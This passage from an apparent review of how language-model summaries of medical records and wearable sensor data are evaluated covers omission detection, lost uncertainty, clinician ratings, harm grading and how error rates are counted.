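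Catching omissions by listing the facts and checking a summary for each one is difficult with ordinary prose. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version contained a chosen fact and the other omitted it. They scored each checker by how often it ranked the incomplete version as more likely to have an omission, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing type of checker scored 0.640, and exact word matching scored 0.512.

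Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It scored between 0.764 and 0.825, but only about 0.6 after they corrected for the effect of rewording the source. Home monitoring has an advantage because simple rules can list the abnormal vital signs in advance, though the result then depends on how good the rules are.

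### How far to trust the figures

The comparison between plots and text is the weakest part of the benchmark. Only Gemini received plots, so its lead can't be divided between the plots and the model. Other studies suggest that both matter. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) gave the same models the same heart recordings as plots and as numbers, and accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points higher with plots. Gemma 3 27B, which was also in the dementia benchmark, gained the most. On a separate set of questions about general time series, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71% and Gemma 3 27B scored 59%, a 12-point difference that is larger than the gain from plots.

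*OpenTSLM* (2025) also reports better results from plots. On a test of recognizing physical activities from sensor data, GPT-4o scored 2.95 out of 100 with numbers and 10.83 with plots, which is still very poor. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for describing time series, found systematic failures in how models relate their text to a plot. A hospital should not assume that switching to plots would solve the problem. Separating the two effects in the dementia benchmark would require giving Gemini all three inputs, ideally with the same instructions.

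Some of the increase in recall from one input to the next probably reflects clearer instructions. The prompt for raw numbers contained no normal ranges and called for "significant spikes/dips". The prompt for statistics listed the ranges and required the words "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". The prompt for plots went further and specified whole sentences, such as the name of the vital sign followed by "was Abnormally High", the exact wording the matching rule searched for.

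The matching rule adds to this. If a model working from raw numbers wrote "systolic pressure reached 177", it would get no credit without a word such as "high", although any doctor would recognize the reading as abnormal. But the rule can't explain the whole failure, because the summaries from raw numbers mentioned only 16% to 46% of the recorded measurements in any form.

The rule also counted some inaccurate summaries as successful detections. On 11 June 2019, one patient's systolic pressure reached 188 at 14:36, and at least six readings between 17:18 and 17:55 were from 173 to 183. The summary reported a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. Shukla and colleagues present this as an example of a misleading summary, but the event still counts as detected because the summary described the pressure as abnormally high. Event recall therefore includes events that a summary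 mentions but describes incorrectly.

The researchers planned to flag every claimed abnormality that matched no event in the data, but they published no figures for these false alarms. Gemini's 45.7% would mean much less if the model had also raised many of them.

Shukla and colleagues do not give the number of duration events, but it was probably small. Duration recall takes only the values 0, 20, 40, 60 and 100%, which suggests that the test days contained about five. So few events would make sense, because a blood pressure reading taken once a day cannot show that the pressure stayed high for 30 minutes. If there were five, Gemini's 100% means five out of five, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

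Similar arithmetic suggests there were roughly 48 abnormal events. Four of the six recall figures above zero match 1, 9, 13 and 16 out of 48. The other two, 36.7% and 45.7%, do not fit that total, so the researchers may have scored some methods on a different number of events. If the total was near 48 for every method, the nine-point lead of plots over the best result with statistics is about four events and could easily be chance. Llama 3 8B's rise from none to 16 events when given statistics is unlikely to be chance.

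Doctors might also disagree with the list of events. The TIHM project's system raised a blood pressure alert only when systolic pressure exceeded 190 or fell below 80, or when diastolic pressure was outside 50 to 110. By that standard, neither the 177 nor the 188 would have triggered an alert. The project's limit for slow heart rates was stricter, so a pulse of 52 would have raised an alert there but counts as normal in the benchmark. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) notes that fixed limits can fail to account for the patient's activity, device faults and what is normal for that person. A systolic pressure of 145 may be routine for one 85-year-old and a sign of trouble in another.

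Event recall also gives every event the same weight. A summary that reported nine slightly raised temperatures and left out a systolic pressure of 188 would score 90%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of how researchers test medical AI, argues against such simple proportions and recommends that a safety-critical omission cap the score regardless of what else the text contains. The TIHM data would allow a test closer to this, because a monitoring team contacted participants to check the alerts, and the published data include the confirmed ones for 49 people. Researchers could measure how many of those alerts each summary mentions, so the test would use verified events instead of generic limits.

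Nobody appears to have repeated the benchmark with newer models. The five models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may do considerably better, especially with normal ranges in the prompt. The closest recent evidence is *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), in which researchers measured how much of the relevant numerical content a range of models included when describing general time series. The researchers' own specialized model included 18.6%, and the other models included between 1.8% and 14.1%. In one example, GPT-5.4-nano, a small recent model, described a stable set of five signals as switching frequently and at elevated risk of anomalies. The descriptions had no clinical purpose, and much of the missing content may not have mattered to a reader, but the results suggest that newer models also omit numbers.

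## Menstrual-health summaries that state uncertain readings as facts

A summary can mention a reading and still mislead by presenting an estimate as a fact. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) measured how often language models do this when they summarize wearable and self-tracked data about the menstrual cycle. The study is only indirect evidence about clinicians because the summaries were for patients, the data were simulated, and no clinician rated the results. It relied entirely on automated scores, several of which failed in ways that matter to anyone who wants to check combined summaries by machine.

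### The records and the instructions

A computer program generated 500 records, each covering one day. It drew the cycle length from published statistics, worked out the phase, and used the phase to help set sleep, heart rate and temperature. Poor sleep, for example, added 4 to 8 beats a minute to the resting heart rate. The program then hid part of each record to imitate how people track themselves. Records for simulated users with an advanced wearable kept about 9 to 12 fields, while those for "minimal trackers" kept 2 or 3.

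These gaps are plausible, but the program only removed values, so the study includes no false readings like those a loose watch can produce. The program also generated no medication lists or clinical notes, so the results apply only to the sensor part of a combined summary.

Each record carried a confidence score, which the program calculated as

confidence = 0.30 + 0.50 × share of diagnostic fields present + 0.20 × clarity of the phase + a little random noise

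Clarity scores ranged from 0.70 for the follicular phase (the days between menstruation and ovulation) to 0.90 for menstruation, which is easy to identify. A follicular record with only a quarter of its fields filled in would score about 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.14 = 0.565. The researchers treated a record as uncertain if it scored below 0.60 or was missing any field.

GPT-4o, the mid-sized Qwen2.5-14B and the small Phi-4-mini each summarized every record under three sets of instructions, producing 4,500 summaries. All three models are well behind current ones. The basic instructions asked for a friendly summary in simple language. The second set added rules, including to make only claims the record supports and to hedge when confidence is low. The third kept those rules and added up to three plain-language definitions from a glossary of medical terms.

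### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Reporting raised heart rate variability (variation in the time between beats) when the record has only temperature | Share of the summary's claims that the record does not support |
| Lost uncertainty | "Your cycle is irregular" instead of "your cycle may be irregular" | Share of uncertain claims that lack a hedge such as "may" |
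| Unsupported diagnosis | Suggesting endometriosis because of mild cramps | 1 if the summary names a disease that is not in the record, otherwise 0 |
| Omission | Leaving out that the phase is uncertain | Share of the record's key fields that the summary does not convey |
| Wrong urgency | Calling an ambiguous drop in heart rate variability "completely normal" | An LLM judge's rating, from 0 for reassuring to 1 for alarming |

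Silent failures are especially hard to notice when a summary leaves out uncertainty. Suppose a record gives the phase as follicular with a confidence of 0.565, and the summary tells the woman that she is in her follicular phase. A reader who checks the phase in the record will find "follicular" and conclude that the summary is right. This check would reveal a wrong drug dose, but it reveals missing uncertainty only if the reader also sees the confidence score and knows what it means.

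### Running the entailment test in both directions

Ayadi and colleagues used an entailment test to find unsupported claims. They checked each claim in the summary against the record, written out as a list of fields and values, and counted any claim that the record did not support as a failure.

To find omissions, the researchers reversed the test. They used the summary as the premise and checked whether it supported a statement made from each key field in the record. The test covered nine fields, including phase, sleep, resting heart rate and symptoms, and skipped any that were empty.

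Suppose a record has three key fields filled in: follicular phase, poor sleep and a resting heart rate of 68. The summary reads, "You are in the follicular phase, and your temperature is rising."

| Premise | Statement | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | She is in the follicular phase | Yes |
| Record | Her temperature is rising | No: unsupported claim |
| Summary | The phase is follicular | Yes |
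| Summary | Sleep was poor | No: omission |
| Summary | Resting heart rate was 68 | No: omission |

The summary scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 for unsupported claims and 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 for omissions. Neither score is likely to catch the lost uncertainty about the phase, since "follicular" appears in both the source data and the summary. The confidence score is not among the nine key fields, even though the researchers cite leaving it out as an example of an omission. Lost uncertainty therefore needed a separate score, which checks for cycle-related words such as "phase" and "ovulation" and then for a hedge.

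Dušek and Kasner had already tried this reversal on short restaurant descriptions in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020). In their example, the data list Blue Spice as a pub by the river, and the text reads, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." Their model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text supports the location and 0.04 that it supports "pub", so it correctly reported an omission. When checking whether the data support the text, it rejected the text because the data don't mention children.

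They also limit the reversed test to texts that are supposed to include every fact in the data. If the writer has to select facts, somebody must first decide which ones belong. A fixed list is enough for nine fields, but a combined summary draws on thousands of readings and years of notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed list by training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would carry into the summary. No comparable collection of doctors' summaries seems to exist for wearable data.

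### What the scores showed

| Model | Instructions | Unsupported claims | Lost uncertainty | Omissions | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 0.264 | 0.293 | 0.219 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | Rules | 0.186 | 0.243 | 0.195 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | Rules and definitions | 0.152 | 0.237 | 0.130 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Basic | 0.190 | 0.299 | 0.176 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rules | 0.165 | 0.275 | 0.147 | 9.7 |
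| Qwen2.5-14B | Rules and definitions | 0.162 | 0.251 | 0.167 | 10.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Basic | 0.273 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 10.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Rules | 0.212 | 0.270 | 0.273 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Rules and definitions | 0.220 | 0.255 | 0.286 | 12.3 |

Averaged over the three models, unsupported claims fell from 0.242 under the basic instructions to 0.188 with the rules added and 0.178 with both the rules and definitions. Uncertain claims stated as definite fell from 0.297 to 0.263 and 0.248. This was the only failure that declined at every step in every model, but the decline was small given that the instructions explicitly told the models to hedge.

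The share of uncertain claims stated as fact may also overstate the benefit. The average number of uncertain claims in a summary rose from 1.17 to 1.76 and then 2.70, because the summaries contained more explanation. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.35 uncertain claims stated as fact per summary under the basic instructions (0.297 × 1.17) and about 0.67 with rules and definitions (0.248 × 2.70). These estimates are rough because the share may vary with the number of claims, but a patient could well have read more uncertain claims stated as fact with the rules and definitions. A summary with no uncertain claims also scores a perfect zero, so a model can do well by not mentioning the cycle at all.

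The omission results differ by model. GPT-4o improved at each step, Qwen2.5-14B did best with the rules alone, and Phi-4-mini got slightly worse each time. Length probably explains some of GPT-4o's gain. Judging by the reported counts of medical terms, its summaries grew from roughly 86 words to 179, which left room for more fields. But length can't explain all of the results, because Phi-4-mini's summaries also grew.

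The summaries from all three models became harder to read. GPT-4o's rose from a seventh-grade to a tenth-grade reading level, an estimate of the years of American schooling a reader needs. Most of the increase came when the rules were added, before the definitions were. The estimate is crude because its formula uses only sentence length and syllables. As Ayadi and colleagues note, it can rate "ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid, as easier than "congratulations". A clinician would have little trouble with the vocabulary, but a summary twice as long takes up more of the visit.

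### Lost uncertainty in other texts

The problem also occurs outside simulated menstrual data. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) gave three models 1,200 real documents, including hospital discharge summaries and radiology and pathology reports, in which they had marked uncertain findings such as "possible pneumonia". When the models wrote handoff summaries for clinicians, they kept only about half of the marked findings and stated 38% to 42% of those as certain. Instructing the models to preserve hedges lowered this rate to between 24% and 29%. In rewrites for patients, the rate was 34% to 40% even with the instruction.

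These percentages should be read with some caution, because about a third of the marked phrases were plain denials such as "no pneumonia", not expressions of doubt. Still, the models clearly tended to remove doubt rather than add it, since they added it to only about 2% of findings. An inability to recognize doubt does not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers showed one of the models a single phrase and asked how certain the phrase was, the model chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. An ordinary similarity score did not reveal the problem, because it stayed around 82% for every model and instruction.

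Models also tend to explain changes in sensor data with causes the data doesn't support. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, asked three small models why a student had slept badly, moved less or felt worse on a given day, and collected 14,922 explanations. The models usually described the change correctly but then blamed stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without evidence. An LLM judge checked each explanation for 16 forms of overreach and found slightly more than two on average. Instructions to stay within the evidence cut the overall overreach score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset, but reduced unsupported causes more consistently than unwarranted confidence. Giving the models more data did not reliably help, and they sometimes used calendar entries and deadlines to tell a more convincing story.

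The equivalent for a cardiologist would be a summary that attributes a slow heart rate to a dose increase. The attribution may be right, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### How the scores themselves went wrong

The rules and definitions first seemed to make the models much worse on the score for unsupported diagnoses, because the software had classed pregnancy and ectopic pregnancy as diseases. The researchers read the flagged summaries and found that nearly all mentioned one of these terms while explaining fertility or ovulation. Once they excluded both terms, at most 3 summaries in 500 were flagged for any model and set of instructions.

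With the correction, the test would now pass a summary that wrongly suggested an ectopic pregnancy, an emergency in which the embryo implants outside the womb. A better test would check whether the summary applies the term to the patient or only explains it.

The glossary definitions caused a different kind of false alarm. When a model followed its instructions and used a definition to explain heart rate variability, the entailment test counted the explanation as a failure because the patient's record did not support it. The researchers then accepted claims that either the record or the retrieved definitions supported, which gave the corrected figure of 0.178 above. The other two sets of instructions included no definitions, so a correct explanation from the model's own knowledge still counts as a failure. The fall from 0.242 to 0.188 is therefore a fair comparison, but the further fall to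 0.178 is less certain.

Some of Phi-4-mini's apparent omissions may not be real, because it tended to discuss a value instead of repeating it, and a strict test can reject a paraphrase. Dušek and Kasner had the same problem when a text described a price under £20 as "cheap". *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes a checker that flagged a list of foods as missing from a summary, even though the summary said the patient was trying to eat less salt. Whether that is an omission depends on what the clinician needs. "Your heart rate was a little low" may be enough for a patient, but a cardiologist deciding on a dose needs the number.

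The lost-uncertainty score can be wrong in both directions. If a record lacks only a blood-oxygen reading, the score counts "you are in the menstrual phase" as unwarranted certainty, although bleeding makes the phase obvious. Any hedge also satisfies the score, even one on a reading that is not in doubt. The urgency score has a more basic fault, because it measures tone but not whether the tone fits the data. The researchers' example of wrong urgency, "This is completely normal", would probably score near zero, which is supposed to be the best result.

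Two of the five scores rely on an entailment model trained on medical text, and nobody compared its outputs in this study with a clinician's judgments. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared two other medical entailment models with doctors on whether a research article supports a medical statement. The models' agreement with doctors, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.18 to 0.26, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, reached 0.54 to 0.59. Checking a list of readings is a different task, so the figures may not carry over, but medical training evidently doesn't guarantee a reliable checker.

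The length of the source records is another obstacle for combined summaries. The entailment model in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) could process only 512 tokens at once, so the researchers often had to cut the source text, which risked removing information a claim depended on. A month of readings and a medical history would exceed that limit, though a one-day record may fit.

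Scores like these are still useful for comparing two versions of a system, as long as the versions don't differ in a way that affects the score itself, as the glossary did. They do not measure how often a summary is wrong. To measure that, a hospital would first have to compare the checker's judgments with people's. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a workable way to do this. Its researchers used a general-purpose language model to check entailment in both directions, adjusted the instructions on ten answers that an annotator had marked by hand, and tested it on 50 others that two annotators had marked independently.

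Such a sample has to include summaries that the checker passed. Ayadi and colleagues found the pregnancy problem by reading flagged summaries, which can reveal false alarms but not the errors a checker misses.

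## What clinicians find when they check hospital chart summaries

Several hospitals have asked clinicians to check AI summaries of medical records. None of these summaries used wearable data, so the results apply only to the record part of a combined summary. Clinicians generally liked the summaries, and they reported omissions more often than hallucinations. The number of errors they found depended heavily on whether they could see the source records and how the researchers counted errors.

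### What ten physicians chose to report

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' feedback on a summary tool built into the Epic record system at UC San Diego Health. A physician picks notes from the patient's chart, and GPT-4 summarizes them using the same instructions each time. In August and September 2024, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried the tool on recent patients' records in a test environment. They rated 208 summaries, 133 positively and 75 negatively, and commented on 147 of them.

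Two reviewers sorted the comments into 11 categories. Praise was the most common, with 71 instances, followed by missing information (46), technical limits (27), formatting (23), confusing content (20) and irrelevant content (17). Hallucinations and other errors of fact came up only 5 times. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's kidney transplant workup, although one of the summarized notes listed it. Kahl and colleagues think the fixed instructions contributed to such gaps, because emergency and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart.

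The tool's length limit also caused omissions. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, counting both the notes and the summary. One physician found that this left room for just two notes. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this problem should be rarer today.

One error concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Kahl and colleagues describe the error inconsistently. They quote a physician's comment that the stenosis was severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. In the paper's discussion, they write that the summary substituted "severe" for "moderate", which literally means the reverse. The comment is probably more reliable, since the physician had seen both texts. If so, the summary understated the severity of the condition, and a doctor relying on it might have delayed considering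 a new valve.

The study shows that omissions happen and which ones physicians mind, but it counts comments instead of errors, so dividing 46 by 147 does not give an omission rate. The paper describes no requirement to compare each summary with its notes, so a physician could have missed an omission and praised the summary. The nine-to-one ratio of missing information to hallucinations is also uncertain. Omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations, which would make the true ratio higher, but physicians can also report as missing anything they would have liked to see, which would make it lower.

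The two reviewers sorted the comments fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.64, but their agreement doesn't show whether the comments were right. The more useful finding for hospitals is that physicians sometimes marked a summary as positive and then criticized it in the comment. A hospital that collected only the positive and negative marks would have missed those criticisms.

### Two blinded comparisons with opposite results

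Researchers can get closer to an error rate by having clinicians score every summary on the same questions, ideally alongside one written by a physician. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) did this at a Dutch university hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Of the 1,065 patients discharged in one week of April 2025, 300 had a finalized letter from a physician, and 292 cases were usable. GPT-4o then wrote a second version of each letter from the patient's notes, using a tool made by Epic. The model received vital signs and laboratory results only where a note mentioned them, so the study does not test how a model handles measurements.

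Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied a much shorter text, the "one-liner" that opens an emergency physician's note. It states in a single sentence who the patient is, the relevant history and the reason for the visit. GPT-4o wrote its own one-liner for each of 99 visits in San Francisco, using notes from the patient's last hospital stay.

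In both studies, clinicians scored the two versions from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written which.

| Study | Measure | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | Completeness (median) | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| | Correctness (median) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| | Conciseness (median) | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| | Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Golchini and colleagues | Accuracy (mean) | 4.18 | 3.40 |
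| | Completeness (mean) | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| | Clinical utility (mean) | 3.88 | 3.21 |

The Dutch clinicians found the model's summaries less complete and trusted them less often. The San Francisco physicians rated the model's sentences higher on every question, but their overall preference was weaker. They preferred the model's version in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's version 56.8% of the time. The confidence interval, 46.4% to 66.7%, includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference.

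The type of text probably explains much of the difference. A discharge letter covers a whole hospital stay, and the physicians who wrote the Dutch letters had finished and approved them. An emergency physician writes a one-liner early in the visit, amid frequent interruptions, and everyone expects it to leave most things out. A third study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), helps rule out the hospital as the explanation. It compared physician and model summaries of 100 stays at the same San Francisco university, and the result resembled the Dutch one. According to the conclusions quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, overall quality did not differ, but the model's summaries were more concise, less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors.

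The prompts also differed: the Dutch model used one general prompt written by Epic. Golchini and colleagues gave their model three similar cases with physicians' one-liners as examples, and they attribute part of its advantage to this.

### How each step of the rating affects the result

Raters who know that a machine wrote a text may judge it more harshly or more kindly. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, four experts rated documents without blinding, and the AI-assisted ones had a recognizable format. Hiding the author's name only partly solves the problem, because the text itself can reveal its source. The Dutch model's summaries were all between 68 and 176 words long, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966, and in earlier work by the same group clinicians could usually tell which texts came from a model. Golchini and colleagues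 had their model use standard medical abbreviations, partly because spelling everything out might have shown raters that a model wrote the text.

The Dutch raters could not see the full record. They could check a summary only against the other version and their own medical knowledge, so they would have missed a plausible invention or an omission common to both versions. Mehri and colleagues report that the raters identified no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) found that model-written hospital courses at New York University contained more invented statements than those written by physicians.

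The San Francisco raters had the notes available to the model, so they could check its claims, but this put the physicians at a disadvantage. The treating physician had examined and talked to the patient, and anything learned that way looked unsupported to a rater who had only the old notes. One rater preferred the model's sentence because the patient was "not actually on oxygen", although the treating physician may have seen her on it that day. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 cases in which the two versions gave different reasons for the visit, but they still consider the model's measured advantage a likely upper bound.

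Most of the Dutch scores were close to 5, and a scale can't show which of two texts is better when both get full marks. Mehri and colleagues also added up the three scores and found the same median total, 14 out of 15, for both kinds of author. In a total, brevity can make up for missing content. A summary that scores 3 for completeness and 5 on the other two scales gets 13 points, the same as a complete but wordy one that scores 3 for conciseness and 5 on the other two.

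Median scores also don't show the worst cases. Twenty of the model's 292 summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of those omitted the clinical course, the main thing a discharge summary is meant to convey, and nine omitted the management plan.

Two clinicians rated each Dutch summary. Their agreement on the model's total scores was 0.87 by Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement. But raters who give nearly everything top marks will agree most of the time, even if they disagree about which summaries are bad.

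When asked whether they would trust each of the model's summaries for routine clinical use, both reviewers accepted 249, both rejected 9, and they split on the other 34. When one reviewer rejected a summary, the other did so only about a third of the time (18 of 52 rejections), so a clinician reading alone could accept a summary that a colleague would reject. Calculated from these counts, the yes-or-no version of Gwet's measure is 0.86, but kappa is about 0.28 because it corrects more heavily for chance agreement when nearly every answer is "yes".

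Golchini and colleagues had only one rater per case, so they could not measure agreement or check whether a second physician would have seen the same errors. Their raters differed considerably in strictness, but this should mostly cancel out of the comparison because each rater scored both versions. Even when researchers measure agreement, the estimate can be imprecise. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons showed moderate agreement, but the confidence interval for completeness reached down to 0.25.

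Several of these studies found problems with dates, which a combined summary needs to relate readings to dose changes. Before Golchini and colleagues added example cases, their model presented chronic conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. The examples greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In the cardiac surgery study, 26 of the 35 lowest ratings for correctness were for cases that initially looked like errors in dating events after the operation.

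Physicians make some of the same mistakes as AI. In one San Francisco case, the physician's and the AI's one-liners both reported a clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had suspected one, but it did not appear on the final scan.

### Drafts that physicians edit

Unlike the raters in these comparisons, who scored texts about other people's patients, 11 hospital physicians at Stanford received draft summaries about their own patients from 1 August to 11 October 2025. The drafts came from MedAgentBrief, a program that runs Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through a series of steps. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds the information it selects as important from each, and tags every new statement with its source note. A final step checks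 for claims that the notes do not support.

The physicians used the draft in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. The gap between omissions and hallucinations fits the program's design, because the tags and the final pass can catch hallucinations but not omissions. Only the note-by-note step checks for omissions, and it relies on the model to identify what is important.

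The physicians rated 88 of the 100 drafts as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Two investigators reviewed that one and concluded that it posed no risk. Stanford University (2026) announced that the findings "showed that the AI-generated summaries were safe", but this sample is too limited to support that claim. Physicians sent feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so if they tended to set aside the worst drafts, the sample leaves out most of them. Even in a random sample, finding no severe harm in 100 drafts would be compatible with a true severe-harm rate of up to about 3%.

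The omissions fell into three groups, according to the passage quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*: plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The researchers add that these omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but this is circular because the study counted an omission only if a physician identified it. These physicians had also been treating the patients, which made omissions unusually easy for them to spot. A cardiologist who reads a combined summary before meeting a new patient would have much less information to check it against.

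The physicians' impressions of how much time the drafts saved did not match the record system's logs. TechTarget reports that more than 65% of the physicians thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The logs showed a median of 7.8 minutes spent per summary, compared with 10.7 before the pilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but the study had no comparison group.

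### How much harm the errors could do

A simple error count gives a missing bunion the same weight as a missing stroke, so researchers often grade each error by the harm it could cause. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* describes a two-stage process in which clinicians first look for incorrect statements, then judge how each could affect the patient's safety, using categories adapted from the World Health Organization.

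*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of harm grading. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarized 100 emergency visits, and two doctors in training compared each summary with the original note. Only 33 of GPT-4's summaries contained no errors, compared with 10 of GPT-3.5's. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 47 omitted relevant information, 42 contained a hallucination and 10 contradicted the note. Both models are now long out of date, and the experiment caused some of the hallucinations. Identifying details had been removed from the notes, and in 15 instances GPT-4 filled in a resulting blank.

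A senior emergency physician then graded every GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The mean was 0.57, but a low mean can include rare dangerous errors. If 99 errors scored 0 and one scored 7, the mean would be 0.07. In this study, three errors scored 4 or higher, meaning at least a potential for permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 filled a blank with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary did not mention that the hospital had activated its stroke team, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

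Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. They worked at Tortus AI, whose product writes notes from consultations, and built a checking platform called CREOLA. Most of their material was transcripts of mock primary care consultations, which GPT-4 turned into notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript. They then did a form of fact enumeration, going through the transcript and marking each relevant sentence that was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

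The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, of which 84 (44%) were major, and 1,712 omitted sentences, of which 286 (17%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. A hallucination in their study was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. In the study by Williams and colleagues, omissions had a higher mean harm score (0.67) than hallucinations (0.42).

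The CREOLA totals combine 18 set-ups of 25 notes each, and results varied widely between them. One set-up produced no major omissions, while another, in which the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations. When the same model makes the list and writes the note, it can lose information before the writing starts, so listing facts is more useful as a check on the finished text.

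### Rates per sentence and rates per summary

The 1.47% hallucination rate that other papers often cite from CREOLA is a share of sentences, while the 42% that Williams and colleagues found is a share of summaries. The nearly thirtyfold difference therefore does not by itself show an improvement. A constructed example with ten summaries shows how little can be inferred about one rate from the other.

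| Ten summaries | Faulty sentences | Rate per sentence | Rate per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sentences each, one faulty sentence in every summary | 10 of 300 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 30 sentences each, all ten faulty sentences in one summary | 10 of 300 | 3.3% | 10% |
| One sentence each, one of them faulty | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10% |

The CREOLA figures can be roughly converted. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 each. If hallucinations were spread at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

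1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. If each of the 191 faulty sentences was in a different note, the share would be 191 ÷ 450, or 42%, exactly the figure for GPT-4's emergency summaries. If the errors clustered in a few notes, it would be much lower. The apparent thirtyfold improvement could therefore be entirely a matter of counting.

CREOLA's omission rate of 3.45% uses yet another denominator, the number of sentences in the transcripts (1,712 omitted out of 49,590). The omissions average 3.8 per note, so nearly every note would have at least one if they were spread at random. Dividing the 1,712 omissions by the number of sentences in the notes instead would give 13.2%.

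The 3.45% omission rate understates how much relevant content the notes left out, because it is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings, repetition and small talk that don't belong in a note. If only a quarter of the sentences belonged there, the model omitted about 13.8% of the relevant ones. Event recall avoids this problem if the list of events is sound.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches CREOLA's rate per sentence, so at least part of that range may come from differences in how studies count hallucinations. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed risks to patient safety.

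The choice of denominator would matter even more with sensor data. Suppose the woman with heart failure had a heart rate below 40 for an hour on each of her three slow nights, and the summary left this out. The omission covers 0.4% of the month's readings (36 of 8,640) and 10% of its nights (3 of 30). If the slow nights were the only clinically significant event that month, the summary missed 100% of the information her cardiologist needed.

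## How cardiac professionals rated their trust in wearable summaries

In *Exploring the Potential of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Support the Sensemaking*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) gave 16 cardiac professionals summaries of wearable and home-monitoring data to use in a decision, whereas the hospital evaluations asked clinicians to judge a text. The participants rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average. The researchers did not establish which summaries were right, so we can't tell from this rating whether the participants trusted them too much. The study is more informative about how a summary changes the way professionals read the data behind it.

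The researchers first described the study in February 2026 and submitted a later version to a journal in July. In that version, an unreviewed preprint, they call the work an exploratory qualitative study and treat the questionnaires as a supplement.

### Six invented patients

The participants worked in cardiovascular rehabilitation and exercise counselling and averaged nine years of experience. Twelve regularly used data that patients collect themselves. The participants' average score on a short chart-reading test was 9.47 out of 12, so they were well equipped to check a summary against a graph.

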